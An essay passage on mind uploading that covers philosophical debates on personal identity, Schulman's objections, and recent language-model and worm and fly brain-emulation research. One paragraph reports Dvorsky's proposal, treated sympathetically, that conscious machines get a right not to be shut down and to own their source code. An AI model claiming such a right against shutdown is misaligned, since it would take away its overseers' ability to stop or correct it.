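The charge is harder to escape for anyone who literally believes that a person is a pattern. Olson understands a pattern as something that many objects can share, as every copy of *Moby-Dick* shares the same arrangement of words. This would solve the problem of duplicates, because two computers running your pattern would contain one person, just as two volumes can be the same book. But an arrangement of words can't fall asleep, change its mind or learn anything. If chairs in a square are moved into a circle, the chairs have a different pattern, but the square pattern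 itself has not changed. People do change, so Olson concludes that a person is at most a particular thing that has a pattern. Every object has a pattern, and having one doesn't explain how a person could get into a computer.

Olson also asks what an uploader would have to do to bring back a person rather than make a replica. Suppose someone scanned Wittgenstein's brain shortly before he died. The British Wittgenstein Society wants to question him about his work but thinks he has suffered enough, so it orders a replica. The Austrian society wants the man himself, to attract visitors. Both societies would load the same scan into the same kind of computer, and nothing they did would make one result Wittgenstein himself and the other a replica.

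Olson argues that people are material things, and that a material thing can't survive having all its matter replaced at once. A shoe, for example, can't be sent by telegraph. Advocates of uploading will say that people differ from shoes in this respect, and Olson admits that some philosophers agree. He objects that they assert this without explaining how it is possible.

### Whether identity matters

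The philosopher Derek Parfit offered a different response to cases like these. Suppose surgeons put the two halves of someone's brain into separate bodies, and both halves go on working. The resulting people can't both be the original, because they are two different people. As Chalmers explains, Parfit held that the original still stands in a special relation to each of them, and that this relation, rather than identity, matters in survival. Parfit didn't discuss uploading, but Chalmers extends the idea to it and considers this the best reply available to an optimist.

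If Parfit is right, Hopkins has asked the wrong question. The person in the next room isn't you, but that person's existence may still give you what you wanted from staying alive. You should then fear the gun much less than you do. Most people would find this hard to believe with a gun at their heads, but Parfit would say their fear assumes something false about identity.

Some people say they already feel as Parfit's view suggests. In Cryosphere Press' *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43 percent of respondents claimed to care as much about the person they would be 200 years after a destructive upload as about themselves today. The survey's author found this baffling. People who answer a survey about cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, are hardly typical, but their answers suggest that people can care about a future upload without first solving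 the problem of identity.

Wang (2026) argues that an upload's continued existence is pointless if it isn't conscious, and that if it is conscious, the consciousness belongs to "it" and no longer to "me." The second claim would persuade Hopkins, but Parfit would ask why it should matter so much that the consciousness is no longer mine.

A similar problem came up at Harvard over preserving brains. John Smart, co-founder of the Brain Preservation Foundation, recommended preserving them chemically after death so that people could upload them later. He announced $100,000 in funding for a prize and wanted the law to give preservation priority over a state's right to perform a destructive autopsy. He compared the choice to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is prudent because so much is at stake, and thought people should preserve their brains now and decide later what to do with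 them. Hayworth, who spoke next, thought someone could almost certainly extract a mind from a brain preserved this way. He also repeated the claim that the self is an illusion. Schulman remarked in The New Atlantis that the main reason for preserving one's brain would then seem to be an illusion as well.

Hayworth could reply, as Parfit might, that people may care about having successors with their memories and plans even if there is no deeper self to save. Smart's wager would then be a bet on having such a successor rather than on surviving. Chalmers thinks that reviving a preserved brain would be like waking someone from a long coma, but that uploading from one, which is what Smart and Hayworth hoped for, raises the same doubts as any other upload.

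### Replacing a brain gradually

Hopkins's example depends on the original and the copy existing side by side, so it has less force if a machine replaces the brain gradually. Chalmers imagines replacing one percent of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that work the same way. Let Daveₙ be the person after *n* months. Identity is transitive (if *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*, then *a* = *c*), so if each Daveₙ₊₁ is the same person as Daveₙ, then Dave₁₀₀, who has no biological brain left, is the same person as Dave.

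Someone could resist by saying that one of the replacements kills Dave. But the surgeons could replace a single neuron at a time, and it is hard to believe that losing one neuron could be fatal. The other option is to say that Dave survives to a slightly lesser degree after each step, as a heap of sand gradually stops being a heap. Chalmers objects that the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains might then be killing us too. A biological theorist can answer that a living brain, unlike the surgeons, replaces its matter with new living tissue.

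Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, especially if they stayed conscious throughout. He then imagines the process taking hours, minutes and then seconds, and asks why an instant replacement should be any different. His answer to Hopkins depends on this last step. Someone could reasonably accept gradual uploading but reject this step, holding that a person survives because of the intermediate stages. We tend to think that a ship remains the same ship when its planks are replaced one by one, but that a duplicate built from scratch is a different ship.

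Kurzweil has been drawn to this position but has also seen a problem with it. In *Who am I + What am I*, Kurzweil (2023) notes that someone could copy him in his sleep without his knowing. If that person told him in the morning that his old body was no longer needed, he "may beg to differ." The copy is therefore not him, and destroying the original would be the end of him. Gradual replacement also leaves a new Kurzweil and no old one, so it ought to be the end of him too. But his body already replaces its particles all the time. He leaves the puzzle unsolved. In *This is your brain on neural implants*, he again grants that the person who results from gradual replacement is "entirely equivalent" to a copy made all at once.

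By 2024 Kurzweil seems to have tentatively favored gradual change. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he expects people to extend their brains with "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud," which would add to a living person rather than duplicate one. According to the philosopher Tyler Bauer, in *The Problem of Smith*, the book treats a copy as probably not the same person but claims that identity would survive the gradual replacement of neurons. Bauer objects that both procedures preserve the pattern, so a person must be something more than a pattern, and he concludes that this is a soul. His objection is good, but his conclusion doesn't follow, because an unbroken stream of consciousness could also make the difference. Kurzweil may still be undecided, since Publishers Weekly's review of the book quotes him wondering whether consciousness "may somehow encompass all copies."

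Most philosophers surveyed about uploading think a person would not survive it. Chalmers cites the 2009 PhilPapers survey, in which 931 professional philosophers considered a teletransporter that destroys a body and rebuilds it from new matter. Of these, 38 percent accepted or leaned toward survival and 31 percent toward death. In the 2020 follow-up, about a thousand philosophers answered a question on uploading itself, in which a digital emulation replaces the brain. Survival was the answer of 27.5 percent, while 54.2 percent chose death and 18.4 percent gave another answer.

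In the same survey in 2020, 35 percent of respondents answered that a person survives the teletransporter and 40 percent that the person dies. The teletransporter rebuilds a living brain, so some of the extra pessimism about uploading probably comes from doubt that a digital emulation would be conscious. The uploading question doesn't separate that doubt from doubts about identity, and it doesn't distinguish gradual replacement from copying.

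### Why Schulman says we shouldn't do it

Schulman also disagreed with Hopkins about what to conclude from the problems with uploading. Hopkins had told the audience that uploading would fail, but Schulman writes in The New Atlantis that the talk should have ended with "this is why we shouldn't do it." If someone did make a duplicate, it might well believe that it had lived the original's life, but its memories, thoughts and feelings about its own past would be false. Schulman thinks it would be impossible to answer whether we could punish the duplicate for crimes it remembers but didn't commit, or deny it credit for achievements it believes are its own. He thinks these questions would throw much of our legal and social order into chaos. He also sees identity as something people have to maintain in practice, in their own lives and with one another.

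Some of these questions have fairly simple answers. We don't convict people just because they sincerely remember committing a crime, and someone who has forgotten a crime may still be guilty. If the original is alive, a court could hold him responsible and let the duplicate go. Chalmers likewise finds it natural that BioDave would keep Dave's possessions and friends, though DigiDave would have some rights of his own.

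Destructive uploading is a harder case. If the upload is a new person, a murderer could escape punishment by being uploaded, although he would have died. If it is the same person, and there are two uploads, a court might have to imprison both for one murder. Schulman is right that existing law assumes one body for each person, but "impossible" is too strong, because a legislature could, for instance, forbid duplicates without forbidding every kind of upload.

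George Dvorsky, another speaker at Harvard, had begun to think about rights for conscious machines. He wanted them to have the same rights as humans and dismissed the opposing view as "substrate chauvinism." He also proposed that they have a right not to be shut down and a right to own their source code. Schulman asked in The New Atlantis (2010) whether these special rights implied a moral difference between humans and machines after all. They need not, because one general right can require different things for different beings. A right not to be shut down may be a machine's version of the right to life, though neither it nor the right to own source code would settle which of two duplicates owns the house.

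### Bodily life

Schulman's last objection is about value, and he only sketches it in a few paragraphs at the end of his closing report on the H+ Summit. Over lunch, he remarked how funny it was that people at a transhumanist conference still had to stop to eat. An organizer agreed that "we still haven't solved the problem of sustenance." Schulman asked whether he didn't like eating. The organizer said he did, but he would rather spend the time learning and improving himself.

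That evening there was a party in a converted garage, with beer and barbecue. People who mostly knew each other online looked around nervously for someone to talk to, and some were pleasantly surprised to like people they disagreed with. Schulman found it strange that people who enjoyed all this also wanted it to end. In The New Atlantis (2010) he argues that none of it could happen among beings who had no need to eat, travel or struggle to get to know one another. He adds that the concepts we use to understand such experiences would lose their "coherence or meaning".

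Losing the concepts would be worse than losing the pleasures, because someone who gives up wine still knows what they are missing. Schulman doesn't explain why the concepts would be lost, but one could argue that hospitality means something partly because guests get hungry and tired, and that a conversation can bring people closer partly because they can't read each other's minds. Beings who had never lived under those conditions might know the words but have little use for them. They also couldn't judge whether they had made a good exchange. Schulman suspects that the transhumanists can't judge it either, since they don't clearly understand what their promised joys would be like.

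The first reader to comment replied that posthumans could still eat, drink and converse in virtual worlds. This is a strong reply to the argument as Schulman states it. Chalmers gives his uploads artificial eyes, ears and limbs, in a physical or a virtual environment, and More also thought that a mind needs some kind of body. An upload could be hungry, sit down with friends and taste the food, and if those friends were also uploads, their company would be as real as anyone's.

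The hunger, however, would be optional. Schulman could say that a need one can switch off is no longer a need, and that a dinner held to satisfy it would be a kind of play. But people already choose limits for what those limits make possible. They fast, climb mountains on foot and play chess by the rules, and these activities don't seem meaningless to them. This reply is weaker for goods that depend on dangers nobody can remove. It would be hard to be brave if everyone had a backup, or to nurse a friend who could be restored by morning.

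The same reader added that the change might be gradual and so feel seamless. That would make it easier to bear, but something could still be lost, since people can drift away from something valuable without noticing. Schulman had wondered in The New Atlantis (2010) whether posthumans would still sit around listening to Fleetwood Mac, or would find it beneath them. A virtual world could contain the record and the chairs, but the people in it might no longer want to listen.

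At the party, Schulman and Ramez Naam, one of the speakers, had agreed that some ways of living are higher than others. They thought Einstein's life was better than that of someone who simply eats ice cream, even if Einstein had never shared his work. The organizer at lunch could have given much the same reason for ranking learning above eating sandwiches. To answer him, Schulman would have to explain why the lower pleasures are worth keeping when they compete with the higher ones, which he does not try to do in the report.

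## 2023 to 2026: what language models and brain simulations show

Schulman wrote at length about artificial intelligence again in the Summer 2023 issue of The New Atlantis, this time about transformers, the neural network design behind ChatGPT. As a computer science student in the 2000s, he had used an older kind of neural network to match textbook titles with their listings on Amazon. It mostly worked, but fixing one set of false matches created three more, and he couldn't imagine anyone building a mind out of such parts. By 2023 he thought it might be time to abandon "deep skepticism" about AI.

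### Raincoats and presidents

Earlier AI had disappointed people who looked at how it worked, because its abilities turned out to be illusory or narrow. Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA mostly repeated people's remarks back to them, yet they told it their secrets even after he explained that it understood nothing. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had real ability, but only at chess, and its engineers had tuned it specifically to beat him. Schulman thinks neither complaint applies to transformers, because they get many different abilities from one general way of learning.

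One of his examples is the question "How tall was the president when JFK was born?" Search engines used to answer 49 feet, the elevation of Kennedy's birthplace, because they associated the words without working out how they fit together. The right answer is 5 feet 11 inches, Woodrow Wilson's height. Cyc could work this out only after someone translated the question into its logical language. ChatGPT answered in plain English and took "president" to mean the president of the United States without asking.

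Another example is the sentence "I left my raincoat in the bathtub because it was still wet." Most people see at once that "it" refers to the raincoat. If asked why, they could say that a bathtub is a good place to dry a coat and that a wet bathtub needs no special care. But they never had to memorize these facts and don't stop to think about them when they hear the sentence. ChatGPT usually interprets such sentences correctly too.

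Schulman explains why this matters with an idea from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI. In the 1960s, Dreyfus noticed that computers could prove theorems but were much worse than four-year-olds at answering questions about very short stories. He argued that understanding a story depends on context that is unstated and perhaps impossible to state. For example, we take for granted that the world is more than five minutes old, though few of us have ever put this into words. Schulman describes this background as a "posture" toward the world. Engineers can't write it all down, because one could draw endless facts from it.

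Schulman thinks ChatGPT has something we would ordinarily call a posture, "or at least a persuasive imitation." If he is right, Dreyfus was wrong to expect computers to keep failing at such tasks, but may have been right about why the older programs failed. ChatGPT learned its background knowledge from text instead of being given it as a list of facts.

### Success with language and the 2009 inference

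In 2009, Schulman wrote that children's stories were still too difficult for computers "despite decades of effort." He counted such failures as growing evidence that the mind is not a procedure. The success of language models weakens this inference considerably. He did not return to it in 2023.

Suppose we want to know whether any program could answer questions about stories. If no such program is possible, researchers are certain to fail. If one is possible, they may still fail to find it. By Bayes' rule, each failure changes the odds as follows:

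odds after failure = odds before × P(failure | a program is possible)

If researchers had a 90 percent chance of missing a program that was possible, their failure to find it should lower the odds that it was possible by only a tenth. We now know that such a program was possible and that capable people missed it for about fifty years, so the chance of missing it was probably high. Their decades of failure were therefore weak evidence that it was impossible.

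Schulman can still defend part of his 2009 argument. He had asked whether anyone could describe the mind as an algorithm "on their own terms," meaning in terms of thoughts and reasons. A language model is an algorithm, but its learned numbers don't describe the mind in those terms. It relies on the general learning techniques that he had called a retreat from the field's original aim. Its success also doesn't show that people understand sentences in the same way, since very different procedures can produce the same result, such as a sorted bookshelf.

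Schulman still denies that these systems are conscious. He says people who see consciousness in ChatGPT "are deceived," and that transformers are therefore "not intelligent in the full sense of the word." He gives no argument for this. In 2009 he wrote that we can never verify the consciousness of any being but ourselves. This would justify doubting that ChatGPT is conscious, but not denying it. It is also still a good reason not to infer experience from fluent answers alone.

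Language models also don't show that anyone could copy a brain. Their developers trained them on text and other data, without having to measure any neurons or decide which parts of a brain matter.

### Control and usefulness

Schulman also predicted in 2009 that if we achieved intelligence without understanding it, we would have "no idea how to control it" and couldn't apply it to anything useful. He was writing about copied brains, but developers of language models also can't fully explain how their models produce answers.

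The prediction looks wrong about usefulness. Schulman himself reports in The New Atlantis that a programmer used AutoGPT, an extension of ChatGPT, to make a basic social media app in under three minutes. He was partly right about control. People could direct ChatGPT to write a green card tutorial as a Shakespearean sonnet, but they couldn't rely on it, because it cited sources that didn't exist and often corrected its mistakes badly when users pointed them out.

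Language models are only loosely comparable to copied brains, because developers train the models to respond to requests, while a copied person would already have their own wishes. That person might refuse to work, but people could at least reason with them. Simulations of worms and flies offer a more direct test, though their nervous systems are much simpler than a human's.

### Simulating a worm

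*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimeter long with 302 neurons. In 1986 biologists published its connectome, a diagram of the neurons and their connections. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it took 15 years to make and combined parts of five worms. It showed about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions.

Simulating the worm has proved much harder than its size suggests. A model that Hiroshima University released in 2004 could respond to virtual pokes on the head but did little else, according to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a more detailed worm that can crawl. But Zanichelli and colleagues explain that signals in its simulation pass only from the neurons to the body, so the worm can't react to what its body meets.

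BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, closes that loop. It simulates 136 neurons, each divided into many small compartments, and a body with 96 muscles. Its builders adjusted the synapses until the simulated activity resembled recordings from real worms. The model then moved toward an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes a smaller model of about 15 neurons that control crawling, with input from more than 100 others. This model reproduces the worm's seemingly random switches between crawling forward and backward. Researchers fitted both models to recordings of neural activity, so their success doesn't show that the wiring alone is enough.

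Simeon and colleagues instead tried to predict neural activity without modeling the biology. They trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict the activity for up to about 20 seconds. They estimated that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

Another team found direct evidence that the wiring diagram is incomplete. They stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often traveled differently than the anatomy predicts, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, small proteinlike molecules that change how neurons behave, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation yet accounts for them.

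Cogburn and Cogburn, in *The Simulation That Failed*, call the worm the best argument against uploading. They reason that if nobody can simulate 302 neurons even with a complete map, simulating the 86 billion neurons of a human brain is a fantasy. Their argument has the same weakness as Schulman's 2009 inference, because simulating a worm may be possible even if people fail for lack of data. No one has yet recorded 90 percent of the worm's neurons at once. The map is also less complete than they suggest. They write that the worms have no "messy individual variation," but as many as 40 to 50 percent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. The worm is good evidence against the claim that a wiring diagram is enough, but not against emulation with better data.

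### Simulating a fly

The fruit fly has far more neurons than the worm, but researchers have had more success predicting its behavior from wiring. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the fly's brain with about 140,000 neurons. They treated every neuron as the same simple device. Its voltage *v* drifts toward a resting value *v₀* and responds to incoming signals *g*, which fade with time:

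τₘ dv/dt = v₀ − v + g

τₛ dg/dt = −g

The constants τₘ and τₛ are 20 and 5 milliseconds. Each neuron rests at −52 millivolts, and it fires and resets when its voltage passes −45 millivolts. All differences between neurons come from the connectome, which provides the number of synapses between them and a prediction of whether each neuron excites or inhibits others. Shiu's team set only one number themselves, the strength of a single synapse. The model predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions.

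In March 2026, Eon Systems, a company where Shiu is head of engineering, connected this model to a simulated body. Andregg (2026) announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy." Eon's video shows it walking toward food, stopping to clean dust off its antennae, and eating.

Two days later, the company explained how the fly worked in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), without repeating the 91 percent figure. The program passes signals between the brain and the body every 15 milliseconds. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, but Eon reads only a handful of them, and its engineers set by hand how much each affects speed or turning. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The company acknowledges that the model mostly lacks learning, hormones and internal states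 such as hunger, and doesn't prove that structure alone can produce a fly's whole range of behavior.

Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington showed why such demonstrations are hard to interpret. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that they connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained a network to translate between the two. The fly walked despite having a worm's brain. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga said that a random network might have done as well as Eon's. Shiu partly agreed and suggested calling the fly a "digital twin" or "embodied model." In Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*, even advocates of emulation objected to talk of an upload and asked for agreed criteria of success.

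The same problem affects any model trained to produce the right behavior. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a movement controller that uses the fly's connectome as its architecture. If training can make a worm's connectome move a fly, getting a fly to walk well with a fly's connectome doesn't by itself show that the connectome is a good model of the fly.

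Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, avoided this problem by training nothing. They built a network of 172,433 neurons from the brain and nerve cord of one female fly, kept Shiu's constants, and put it in a simulated body. They also made a control version in which each neuron kept its number of connections but had them with different partners. Twenty simulated flies then searched nine arenas for a total of 32 sources of odor:

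| Version | Sources reached, on average |
|---|---|
| Original wiring | 30.25 of 32 (95%) |
| Rewired | 5.80 (18%) |
| Mushroom body removed | 3.45 (11%) |
| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 (7%) |

The mushroom body is a part of the fly's brain involved in learning about odors. The comparison with the rewired fly is strong evidence that the particular wiring matters, but the 95 percent figure makes the result sound broader than it is. A rule written by the researchers calculates the odor's direction, and the network only determines how strongly the fly should approach or avoid it. When Minnick and colleagues removed the mushroom body and set that strength to a fixed value by hand, the flies again reached every source in a simpler arena.

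They also tested 15 pathways whose role in real flies is known, after defining success in advance. Seven passed, four worked only in part or under special conditions, and four failed. One of the partial failures was the pathway that makes a fly jump away from danger. In a real fly, electrical connections called gap junctions help carry the final signal to the muscles that launch the jump, but the connectome records only chemical synapses. When the researchers added a connection by hand to stand for the missing electrical one, the signal got through.

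This study also tests Schulman's prediction about control. The researchers taught the simulated fly to avoid an odor by weakening certain synapses in the mushroom body, as happens in real flies. But the fly learned to avoid the odor even when it was absent during training. About two-thirds of the neurons that should have represented the odor were firing without it. After the researchers reduced one class of synapse to 15 percent of its original strength, the fly learned to avoid the odor only if it had smelled it during training.

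The researchers could therefore control a model they didn't fully understand, and experimenting on it helped them understand it better. But they succeeded partly because biologists already knew how flies learn and that only 5 to 10 percent of these neurons respond to an odor in a living fly. Schulman was right that control requires understanding, but he wrongly assumed that people who copy a brain would have none.

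### Which level has to be copied

The fly results suggest that the right level of detail may depend on what one wants to reproduce. Identical, highly simplified neurons were enough to predict much of feeding and grooming. Modeling the escape pathway required adding electrical connections, and modeling realistic learning required synapses of different strengths. Neither addition required simulating molecules, which supports Sandberg and Bostrom's hope that a simple rule can sometimes replace the underlying chemistry. In both cases, though, the researchers already knew what the real fly does.

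In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) argues that optimism about emulation depends on the connectome being enough, and that it probably isn't. Serotonin, dopamine and many other chemicals change how neurons work without changing how they are connected. In the worm, such chemicals affect every neuron and synapse. Drugs can make a person calm, excited or sleepy, probably without altering the connectome. An emulation based on wiring alone might therefore fail to preserve the person's temperament.

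Mandelbaum says believers in emulation must then either accept the biological view of consciousness or remain functionalists but look for the important functions below the level of the neuron. The further down they look, the more they have to measure and understand, so emulation loses its main attraction, which was that nobody would need to understand the whole brain first.

Mandelbaum reports an argument for the biological view by the philosopher Ned Block. In a well-known experiment, people briefly see three rows of four letters. If a cue then tells them which row to report, they can name three or four letters from any row it picks. Without a cue, they can name only three or four letters in total. Block concludes that they consciously see all twelve but can't access them all, so consciousness can't simply be information being available for use. A functionalist can answer that every row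 was available, since people could report whichever one the cue picked. Mandelbaum doesn't endorse the biological view, but thinks it is still a serious possibility.

The second option is less damaging than he suggests. Some participants in the Oxford workshop already expected to model the concentrations of chemicals inside cells, which would take much more data than a wiring diagram but far less than copying every molecule. Mandelbaum is right that needing this data makes emulation harder, and that a complete connectome would not mean emulation was close. He doesn't claim to have shown that uploading is impossible.

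He also raises a different version of Schulman's worry about control. If wiring alone doesn't reproduce feelings, an upload might have no desires, and perhaps no beliefs either. It would be a "giant calculator" that we could neither understand nor persuade to do anything. That would be a problem for anyone who wanted uploads to do useful work, and a worse problem for anyone who hoped to survive as an upload.

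Researchers are still far from mapping even the wiring of a human brain. The largest piece imaged in enough detail to see synapses is about one cubic millimeter. Researchers have identified about 16,000 cells in it but have fully checked the tracing of only 104 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At that price, reconstructing a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the cost will fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the total to $86 billion.

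Mapping may continue to get cheaper, because preserved tissue can be kept for as long as the work takes. Recording a living brain is harder, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-cell recordings in mammals to cover only part of the brain for the foreseeable future. To emulate a particular person, researchers would therefore have to infer from the preserved structure how most of that person's neurons had behaved, which they can't yet do reliably even for a worm.
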